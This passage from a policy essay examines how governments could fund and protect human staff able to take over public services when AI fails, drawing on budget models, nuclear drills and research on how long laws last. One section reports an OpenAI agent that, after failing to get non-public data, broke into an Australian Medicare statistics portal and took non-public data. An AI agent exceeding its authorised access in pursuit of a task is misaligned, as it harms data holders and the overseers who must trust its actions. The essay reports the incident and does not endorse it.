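But a government can shrink its staff without laying anyone off. Attrition removes the oldest staff first, the opposite of a layoff by seniority. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most federal hiring and then offered employees several months' pay if they resigned. About 150,000 accepted. The IRS's staff losses that year came largely from departures of this kind. Legal protections for staff also depend on the government's willingness to keep them. In March 2025 the president ordered many agencies to stop collective bargaining, citing national security, and the unions challenged the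 order in court.

Unions also defend jobs more reliably than skills. Suppose the benefits agency's union won a guarantee that all 200 posts would stay for ten years. The agency could comply by giving the caseworkers other duties, such as answering letters about the AI's decisions, and the union would have little reason to object if pay and conditions were good. After ten years the agency would have 200 experienced employees, few of whom could decide a claim. Strong unions would make the agency less likely to abolish its fallback, but the staff it kept might be unable to take over from the AI.

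### If AI keeps failing

A standby team is easiest to defend when the AI fails often. The budget office in the earlier example would disband the team after seven straight years without a serious failure. If the true chance of a serious failure were 5 percent a year, the chance that the first seven years would pass without one would be 0.95⁷, or 70 percent. It would be 48 percent if the yearly chance of failure were 10 percent, and 21 percent if it were 20 percent. It would fall below 5 percent only if the yearly chance of failure were about 35 percent, or roughly one serious failure every three years. An agency would probably not give all its claims to an AI that failed so often.

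Failures elsewhere might keep officials alert even if their own AI worked well. Australia has had such a warning. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages the government released to parliament. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, running inside the company without the usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

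The company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

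The government then moved quickly. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that at the end of September it told departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems. On 10 November it announced plans for independent checks of AI models, changes to the criminal law, and an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review and begun to carry them out. Legislation is due in 2027.

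Most of this concerns the conduct of AI companies and the security of government networks. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), predicts more incidents. It advises agencies to use more AI in their cyber defences, get rid of old technology and continue moving data into secure central systems. This is sensible, since old software often has many security flaws, but it would leave an agency with fewer of the things a human fallback needs. A review of outdated technology would list for removal the older rule-based software that the imaginary benefits agency might keep as a parallel system. If the AI and the standby team use the same central database, one attack could also cut both off from their records.

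The review does say that AI will change the likelihood and severity of many kinds of emergency, and that the agencies responsible for responding to them need to reassess their plans. An agency doing so might ask how it would work without its own AI. Referring to the specialists who would test AI models and investigate incidents, the Australian Computer Society asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The question applies equally to people who could take over public services.

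Medicare kept running throughout, and the agent belonged to a company that was not supplying the portal. Nobody had a reason to call on standby staff, so the breach is limited evidence of what Australia would do if an AI it relied on stopped working. It suggests that after an alarming failure a government may look first for better technology and stricter rules for suppliers. In the United States, AI adoption has continued despite a year of similar disclosures. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (December 2026) that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

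### A wary public

Surveys have repeatedly found that more Americans are worried than excited about AI. A politician who promised that human staff would always be able to run the benefits system might expect to be popular.

Paper ballots show that distrust of machines can lead governments to pay for a backup. Voters could see the appeal of a paper record without understanding the software, and supporters of both parties could imagine losing an election because of a fault or a hack. Every voter has a stake in the count, whereas far fewer people claim disability benefits, and those who do tend to have less political influence. A tax office affects almost everybody, so taxpayers might be better able to demand that a person be available.

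But having staff available to the public is different from having staff who can replace the AI. Someone who dislikes automated decisions will probably ask to speak to a human on the phone, or for an official to review a refusal. An agency can provide both while its AI is running. It might then point to its call centre and appeals staff as proof that people are in charge, although neither group could decide 4,000 claims a day, or even the tenth that are urgent.

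Wariness of AI may also fade as people get used to it. If claimants get correct decisions within minutes for several years, many may stop worrying about who makes them. Until then, general unease about AI might make voters more willing to support a standby team if asked, but it gives a finance ministry no particular reason to protect $24 million for staff the public never meets.

### Would the savings from AI make fallback affordable?

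If AI makes government much cheaper, a small part of the savings could pay for people to stand by. The imaginary agency would have needed 500 caseworkers to match its AI, which at $120,000 each would have cost $60 million a year. A standby team of fifty would cost $6 million a year, and the agency would still be far better off than before, even after paying for the AI.

The team of 200 looks less affordable. It would cost $24 million, or 40 percent of the gross saving, and drills would add to that. A minister who had promised to save $60 million would have to explain why the agency was spending so much of it on caseworkers. The cost looks smaller next to the benefits themselves. Suppose the agency pays a million people $1,500 a month, or $18 billion a year. The 200 caseworkers would then cost about 0.13 percent of that amount, which seems a modest expense for making sure that the poorest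 claimants still receive their benefits.

Budget officials usually compare a programme with the next best use of the same money, though, rather than with everything else the government spends, and an agency can always find another use for $24 million. The government closed Loran-C even though it was cheap, and kept the VOR beacons, which cost roughly twice as much. A low price helps a fallback only if someone with influence wants to keep it, and a small programme may have fewer such supporters than a large one.

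### Will institutions change slowly?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation to study how society can adapt to advanced AI, which they regard as transformative. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast those capabilities improve.

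*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that where safety is critical, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. If they are right about the pace, the prediction is wrong for now, or at least early. An agency that takes fifteen years to hand its claims to an AI will have people doing the work for most of that time, so it will have a working fallback without paying for one separately. In *AI as Social Technology*, which the same institute published later, in May 2026, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the idea that even artificial general intelligence promises a bureaucracy without people. However, the people who remain might write policy and settle disputes, and have no more experience of ordinary claims than the standby team.

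Slow change would only postpone the problem, because the skills and the staff could still be gone by the time the agency finished its transition. Governments also sometimes change quickly, as with the American workforce cuts of 2025, which took months. An institution that adapts slowly would also be slow to rebuild a team of caseworkers once it had lost them.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. Calculating a payment is easy to check, whereas deciding how far an illness limits someone's life is more open-ended. If the gap lasts, agencies will have a good reason to leave the hardest claims to people, who would then stay in practice by doing real work. This is probably the article's most hopeful point for human fallback, because no one would have to pay for idle staff. It is also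 the least secure, since it would hold only while AI had trouble with such judgements.

Kapoor and colleagues' discussion of resilience, by which they mean society's ability to withstand harm from AI, supports the prediction more than it undermines it. They favour a broad set of defences against the risks of AI, and they want resilience, which they call the most neglected of these, to become central. A tested human fallback would fit that aim well. But if governments already neglect resilience while AI is new and the public is nervous, there is little reason to expect them to spend more on it after AI has worked well for ten years.

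Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and insist that technology fit around them. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars despite evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. The same criticism could apply to a union that defended caseworkers' posts in the name of fallback, or to a regulator that demanded two pilots after the evidence had changed. Kapoor and colleagues do not discuss standby teams, but their reasoning suggests that an agency should first decide what it must be able to do without its AI, and then keep the people needed for that. It may need fewer people than it used to employ, and they may need different skills.

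## What would make human fallback hard to cut?

A standby team might be harder to cut if it had daily work, outside supporters, regular tests or steadier money. Six designs might provide these: a reserved share of live cases, an enforceable right to a human decision, AI-off drills with published results, AI authority that lapses after a failed drill, an independent auditor, and funding from fees. None has much of a record with government AI, so the best evidence comes from nuclear power and from research on which laws last.

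### Real cases for the standby team

The law could reserve a tenth of the imaginary benefits agency's claims, 400 a day, for the standby team. A computer would pick them at random and add a few involving rare illnesses. The caseworker would get the claimant's original documents instead of the AI's summary, and she would decide the claim and write the reasons without seeing the AI's answer.

How much practice each person gets matters more than the team's share of the claims. On a team of 200, each person would decide two claims a day, about a quarter of a full day's work. That may be too little. In the simulation by Park and colleagues, people who did a fifth of the work themselves kept less than a third of their full skill, though the simulation's numbers are not very reliable. On a team of fifty, each person would decide eight claims a day and stay fully in practice.

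If claimants had an enforceable right to a human decision, some of the team's claims would come from people who had asked for one. A claimant could tick a box on the form, and a caseworker would handle her claim from the start. If the agency missed a deadline of, say, 30 days, she could go to a tribunal, which could order a decision and award compensation. If 100 claimants a day ticked the box, the agency would pick another 300 claims at random to bring the team's daily total to 400.

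The right would also give people outside the agency a reason to care about the team. Claimants would be waiting for its decisions, and their doctors and advisers would know caseworkers they could phone.

### What live cases would do to the budget

In the earlier budget example, a team of 200 cost $24 million a year, would save $400 million in a serious failure, and broke even at a 6 percent yearly chance of one. If the team also does live casework worth $14 million a year, its net cost falls to $10 million and its break-even probability to 2.5 percent (10/400). The budget office's estimate of the yearly chance of failure, 1/(10 + n) after n quiet years, falls to 2.5 percent when n is 30, so the team would last about 30 quiet years instead of six.

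The agency also becomes much less likely to disband a team it has never used. By the office's estimates, the chance of 31 quiet years in a row is 22.5 percent, compared with 56 percent for the seven quiet years after which the idle team was disbanded.

| Yearly value of live casework | Net cost of the team | Break-even probability | Quiet years it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24 million | 6% | 6 |
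| $7 million | $17 million | 4.25% | 13 |
| $14 million | $10 million | 2.5% | 30 |
| $20 million | $4 million | 1% | 90 |

These results depend on what the casework is worth. Because the AI could have decided the same claims for almost nothing, the agency can count the caseworkers' salaries as the value of their work only if it would otherwise have to pay someone else to do it. Fourteen million dollars would pay about 117 caseworkers, which is a reasonable figure if the agency needs that many people anyway to hear appeals, check the AI's decisions and serve claimants who ask for a human. If the law requires none of this, the value could be far lower. An enforceable right to a human decision would therefore help the team in budget decisions as well as in court, because the agency could no longer save the money by dismissing the people who did the work.

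Live casework can also hurt claimants. At the error rates assumed earlier, 10 percent for caseworkers and 2 percent for the AI, 117 caseworkers deciding 936 claims a day would make about 27,000 more mistakes a year than the AI would. If the average mistake did a little over $500 of harm, the total harm would offset the $14 million.

The agency could avoid most of this harm by having the AI also decide the claims picked at random. If the caseworker and the AI agreed, the decision would go out, and if not, a senior caseworker would settle it. If the caseworkers' errors were independent of the AI's, they would disagree on about 46 of the 400 claims a day, enough work for six people. If the senior caseworkers were also wrong a tenth of the time, about five claimants a day would get a wrong decision, compared with eight if the AI had decided alone. The real gain would probably be smaller, and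 it could disappear if senior caseworkers tended to side with their colleagues.

Deciding claims a second time doesn't save anyone else work, so its value lies in the errors it catches. If the AI misread a new law and wrongly refused one claim in a hundred, the daily sample would include about four of those refusals. Within a month, the agency would have more than a hundred similar disagreements to investigate.

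### Drills with something at stake

The proposed 72-hour test, designed for chemical plants, would require an institution to show that it could operate without AI for that long within agreed margins of error. It would also measure how long people took to gain control. A plant might have to be stable under manual operation within 30 minutes. In the proposal's imaginary exercise, the operators expect to manage this in 15 to 30 minutes but take considerably longer. An agency could easily find out whether its own staff were similarly overconfident.

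In the benefits agency, 12,000 claims would arrive during a 72-hour drill, about 1,200 of them from people with no other income. The time to manual control would be the hours it took before the team was deciding those urgent claims as fast as they came in. To pass, the team might have to reach that point within four hours, decide every urgent claim within two days, and get no more than 12 percent wrong. With 1,200 claims, the agency could measure an error rate of around 10 percent to within about two percentage points. It would publish all results, including failures.

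During most drills, the AI could keep deciding the other claims out of the team's sight, so that nobody had to wait. But the team might depend on something the AI was still doing in the background, such as indexing medical files, so every few years one regional office would have to switch it off completely. Under the 72-hour proposal, the AI would come back as an adviser at first, while staff kept doing the work and compared its answers with their own.

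A three-day drill would not show how well the team could train new caseworkers during a long failure. The agency could test this separately by giving the team ten recruits and counting the weeks until the recruits could decide claims correctly.

An agency could ignore a bad drill result unless it had consequences. The law could therefore make the AI's authority to decide claims lapse every two years unless the agency had passed a drill. But switching the AI off after a failed drill would leave 4,000 claims a day to staff who had just shown they could not handle them. The director would ask for an exemption, probably with good reason.

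A lapse in stages would be easier to enforce. After one failed drill, the agency could not give the AI new kinds of decisions or cut its own staff, and it would have to repeat the drill within six months. After a second failure, the AI could still approve claims, but a person would have to decide every refusal. If the AI refused a quarter of claims, this would take 125 fully practised caseworkers. That would be difficult for the agency but possible, and claimants whom the AI approved would still get their money on time.

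An independent auditor would run the drill and report to the legislature instead of the agency's director. The auditor would choose the date and the claims, and employ a few experienced caseworkers to mark the team's decisions. If the agency used its AI to mark the decisions, the team would lose marks whenever it was right and the AI was wrong. The government would have to respond publicly to the auditor's report within, say, 60 days.

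### How nuclear power stations rehearse

American nuclear power stations already work under rules like these. According to *About Emergency Preparedness* by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a plant's licence requires its operator to maintain an emergency plan, and the NRC evaluates how the operator carries it out in exercises that simulate real emergencies. The NRC's *Emergency Exercise Schedule* sets out a two-year cycle of evaluated exercises for operators and for state, tribal and local governments. NRC staff usually join four full-scale exercises a year.

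In an inspection procedure issued in July, the NRC (2026) tells inspectors to independently observe the exercise and the operator's own review afterwards, and to check what the operator has done about weaknesses found in drills. They must then determine whether the operator's performance gave reasonable assurance that it could protect the public.

Operators pay for much of the federal work. Under federal regulations published by eCFR, the disaster agency FEMA charges them for its part in emergency planning, including writing the exercise scenarios, so it does not need taxpayers to fund its share. The fees do not cover the work of other federal agencies.

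Disasters have helped keep these rules strong. The NRC says its emergency rules draw on lessons from the Three Mile Island accident, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Fukushima disaster. A benefits agency whose AI had worked well for twenty years would have no comparable failures of its own to remind officials why they need human fallback.

Even so, operators and governments have pressed for looser rules. In December 1992, the Virginia Electric Power Company asked for an exercise at each site every two years instead of annually, arguing that the annual exercise was only one of many signs of a plant's readiness. The NRC changed its rule in 1996. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it also dealt with postponements of the two-yearly exercises.

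The largest change may come from a wholesale revision of the commission's regulations, which President Trump ordered in May 2025 and the commission proposed in July 2026 in NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. A new plant would still have to complete an exercise before loading fuel, but the exercise would no longer have to take place within the two years before fuel loading or licensing. If the new plant stood beside an existing one with a similar emergency plan, one exercise could count for both.

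The proposal would also shrink the area in which officials must plan for immediate protective measures such as evacuation. For large reactors, this area now extends about ten miles from the plant, but it could extend as little as two. For reactors with less than 300 megawatts of thermal power, it would end at the site boundary. The commission does not require a finding that local governments' plans are adequate when the area ends there, so those governments would lose a legal reason to stay prepared, although FEMA could still help them.

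The commission has good arguments for this. It cites decades of studies suggesting that the ten-mile area was larger than necessary, and it points out that evacuations can harm people. Requiring operators of very small reactors to plan for the same disaster as operators of large ones would be wasteful. But fallbacks also shrink this way when the main system has a good record. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), officials said the whole package, which includes emergency planning, could save the commission and the industry up to $1.86 billion. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the commission's chairman as aiming to have a final version reviewed "around the end of this year or perhaps early next year".

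The nuclear example shows that a government can keep requiring regular, graded exercises for more than thirty years. It gives less reason for confidence in penalties, because the commission has the most power over a new plant before it loads fuel, when nobody yet depends on its electricity. A benefits agency's auditor would likewise have the most power before the AI took over, so the agency should have to pass its first drill while most of its caseworkers still work there.

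### Fees instead of yearly votes

A levy on the AI's supplier could pay for the standby team. Suppose the supplier charges the benefits agency $20 million a year and the team's net cost is $10 million. The levy would take half of the supplier's fee, so the supplier would probably raise its price and the agency would end up paying most of the levy. The levy would still make the team harder to cut, because the agency could not keep the AI and drop the team without a change in the law. Anyone comparing the AI with human staff would also see more of the AI's true cost.

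A percentage levy would raise less money as AI became cheaper. If the supplier's price fell by 90 percent, so would the team's income. A fixed charge for each decision would be safer. The agency's AI makes about 1.46 million decisions a year, so a charge of about $7 each would raise the $10 million.

Charging the public for human fallback would suit some offices better than others. Passport applicants already pay a fee, and a few dollars more could keep staff ready to issue urgent passports by hand. People claiming disability benefits should not have to pay for the agency's backup staff.

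A programme's source of funding may affect how long it lasts. In a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, the researcher Stuart Kasdin reported that American programmes funded by yearly appropriations were more likely to end at any given time than entitlements or tax breaks. Programmes with a dedicated income, such as Social Security, tended to last longer. These programmes differ in many other ways, including popularity, so a levy might not give a standby team the same protection. Kasdin also found that health and income support programmes tended to end sooner than others, which is a bad sign for a standby team attached to a benefits agency.

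### Why supporters matter more than wording

All six designs would probably need a law, which the government could later repeal or neglect. In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major American reforms after they passed, in areas from taxes to airline deregulation. He argues that lasting reforms break up the old political arrangements around an issue and replace them. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes the book's subject as reforms made for the general public without powerful interest groups behind them, a description that would also fit a standby team.

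Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that policies last longer when they build a coalition with a stake in them, when people or firms make investments that would be hard to reverse, and when opponents become weaker or divided. President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, the Affordable Care Act, is an example. Its protection for patients with existing illnesses was popular and survived. Its tax on expensive health plans and its board to control costs were both repealed, although economists had considered them among the law's most important parts. All three provisions were in the statute, so its wording cannot explain why only the first survived.

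Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, had supporters from the start. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Johnson was confident older people would mobilise to protect their new benefits. By contrast, the 2018 law requiring a backup for GPS created no group of users who would notice that the backup had not been built.

A right to a human decision would do most to create users who defend human fallback. A claimant waiting for a caseworker's decision needs the caseworker to be competent, whereas a union might settle for keeping the jobs. But the right would take time to attract supporters. Patashnik cites research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell which found that federal programmes are most vulnerable in their first ten years. OMB withdrew its opt-out long before people could have come to rely on it.

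The same research suggests that government programmes last longer than the budget example implied. Only about 15 percent ended within twenty years, whereas a 5 percent risk every year would have ended 64 percent. But a standby team is usually one line in an agency's budget, without a law of its own. A programme can also keep its name while losing most of its staff. Young programmes had a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of either ending or changing form.

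The evidence that policies create their own supporters is mixed. *How long do policy changes matter*, a study that mainly covers referendums in American states, found no sign that they do. Its data best fitted the explanation that people lose interest after the vote, so nobody reopens the question. Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) says that groups organise to protect a law and that the public often comes to see it as permanent.

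Whether policies last because they have supporters or because of inattention, a legal right or a levy would protect human fallback better than yearly funding. A legal right creates supporters. Inattention helps a right or levy last, because each continues until somebody repeals it, but it hurts a team that needs new money every year.

### How each design could be defeated

A new government with a majority could repeal any of these designs, most easily if only its opponents had voted for them. Patashnik cites a study by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead that found a law backed by the whole majority party was more likely to be repealed than one backed by half of each party. A weaker law with support from both parties might therefore protect the team for longer than a stronger one passed on a party-line vote.

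A government could also keep the right to a human decision but cut the staff who provide it. If the wait for a caseworker grew to a year, most claimants would choose the AI, and the agency could cite low demand as a reason to cut more staff. To prevent this, the law could require the agency to make provisional payments to anyone whose claim had passed the 30-day deadline, so that delay would cost it money. Some people would receive payments they were not entitled to, so this would work only if the team was large enough to make late decisions rare.

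Waivers like those in M-25-21 could let agencies avoid the drills and the lapse rule without a repeal. A better rule would let only the auditor or the legislature grant a waiver, limit it to six months, and bar waivers based on staff shortages the agency caused. Some waivers would still be legitimate, such as during a pandemic.

When drills have consequences, agencies also have a reason to make them easy. A director who might lose her AI could find out the date in advance, prepare her best forty caseworkers and arrange for simple claims. The auditor can prevent much of this by choosing the date, the staff and the claims. Separating practice from examination would also help. The team could hold frequent private drills with no penalty for finding faults. Every two years, the auditor could grade a drill and check whether the agency had corrected the faults, much as NRC inspectors do.

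Suppliers would resist a levy, and they could fairly argue that a company with a very reliable AI should pay less than one whose AI often fails. The government could base each supplier's charge on its record, but suppliers would then have a reason to hide near misses. A finance ministry could also spend the money on something else once the fund had grown over several quiet years. Paying the team directly from each year's levy would leave the ministry less to take.

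Managers could weaken the reserved share by letting caseworkers consult the AI to save time. The agency would still report that people had decided 400 claims a day, even if they had only checked the AI's answers. To detect this, the auditor would need records of what each caseworker saw before deciding each claim.

The auditor may be the easiest part to weaken, because it is a small office with no public following. Its staff would face the same loss of skill as the standby team they test. After twenty years, the only people able to check a decision on a difficult claim might be members of that team. The auditor could recruit lawyers who represent claimants, but they would need to have kept handling difficult cases themselves.

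### Which combinations would hold up?

The benefits agency would probably do best to combine a right to a human decision, a reserved share of claims that fills the rest of the team's time, and drills run by the auditor. The right gives the team supporters and necessary work, the reserved share keeps everyone in practice even if few claimants use the right, and the drills test whether the team could cope without the AI. Having both the AI and a caseworker decide the reserved claims should limit the harm from human mistakes, and claimants could be shown the error rates before they choose a human.

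A levy would add protection if the government could get it passed. The lapse rule is riskier because it depends on drills being run honestly and on the government being willing to enforce it, but it could still limit any expansion of the AI's authority. None of these designs would do much on its own. Drills without live work would test people whose skills were fading, and an auditor without a constituency could report the decline every year while the legislature ignored it.

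Even with this combination of designs, a determined government could still cut the team, because it would both pay for the team and set the rules protecting it. Airlines, by contrast, pay for a second pilot under rules they don't set. The designs would mainly protect the team against neglect, attrition and a budget office's yearly recommendation to cut it.

A smaller team would be easier to defend. Suppose the agency kept sixty caseworkers for claimants with no other income and used its older software to find their claims. If 15 percent of the team were absent, the other 51 could still decide about 400 claims a day. The full team would cost $7.2 million a year. Because the worst harm falls on the poorest claimants, suppose the team could prevent $250 million of the $400 million loss. It would then break even at a 2.9 percent yearly chance of failure. The agency could justify keeping the team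 through 24 years without a failure, even if it gave the team's live casework no value. However, a smaller team would have fewer people to train recruits during a long failure.

### Where fallback is not worth the cost

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes tasks by features that include how severe a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, and whether its effects can be undone. The paper is about handing work to AI safely, but the same features help show where an agency needs people who can take over. Urgent benefit payments need this fallback because a missed payment can lead to an eviction that is hard to reverse. The case is even stronger for decisions to detain someone or remove a child from a family. For work with such serious consequences, the paper suggests that careful monitoring could make AI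 more expensive than a person.

At the other extreme, an office that issues fishing permits could wait until its AI works again. Suppose five standby staff cost $600,000 a year and would save $2 million in a serious failure. They would break even at a 30 percent yearly chance of failure, three times the budget office's first estimate. Even if they did live work that covered half their pay, the break-even chance would be 15 percent. The office should keep a copy of its records and a switch-off plan, and let people fish on their old permits during an outage. Standby teams are also hard to justify for AI that drafts reports, summarises letters or translates leaflets, as long as ordinary staff can still do the essential parts more slowly.

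Kasdin warns that governments often try to lock money away for as long as possible, which makes it harder to end programmes that work badly or to respond to new needs. An agency would have this problem if it gave its fishing permit team the same legal protection as its benefits team.

For some functions, human fallback would fail however much the agency spent on it. People cannot inspect millions of network connections a day for signs of a cyberattack, or make thousands of decisions within seconds. A standby team of analysts could never take over this work, so the agency would do better to spend the money on a second, independent system and on staff who have practised disconnecting the less important services.
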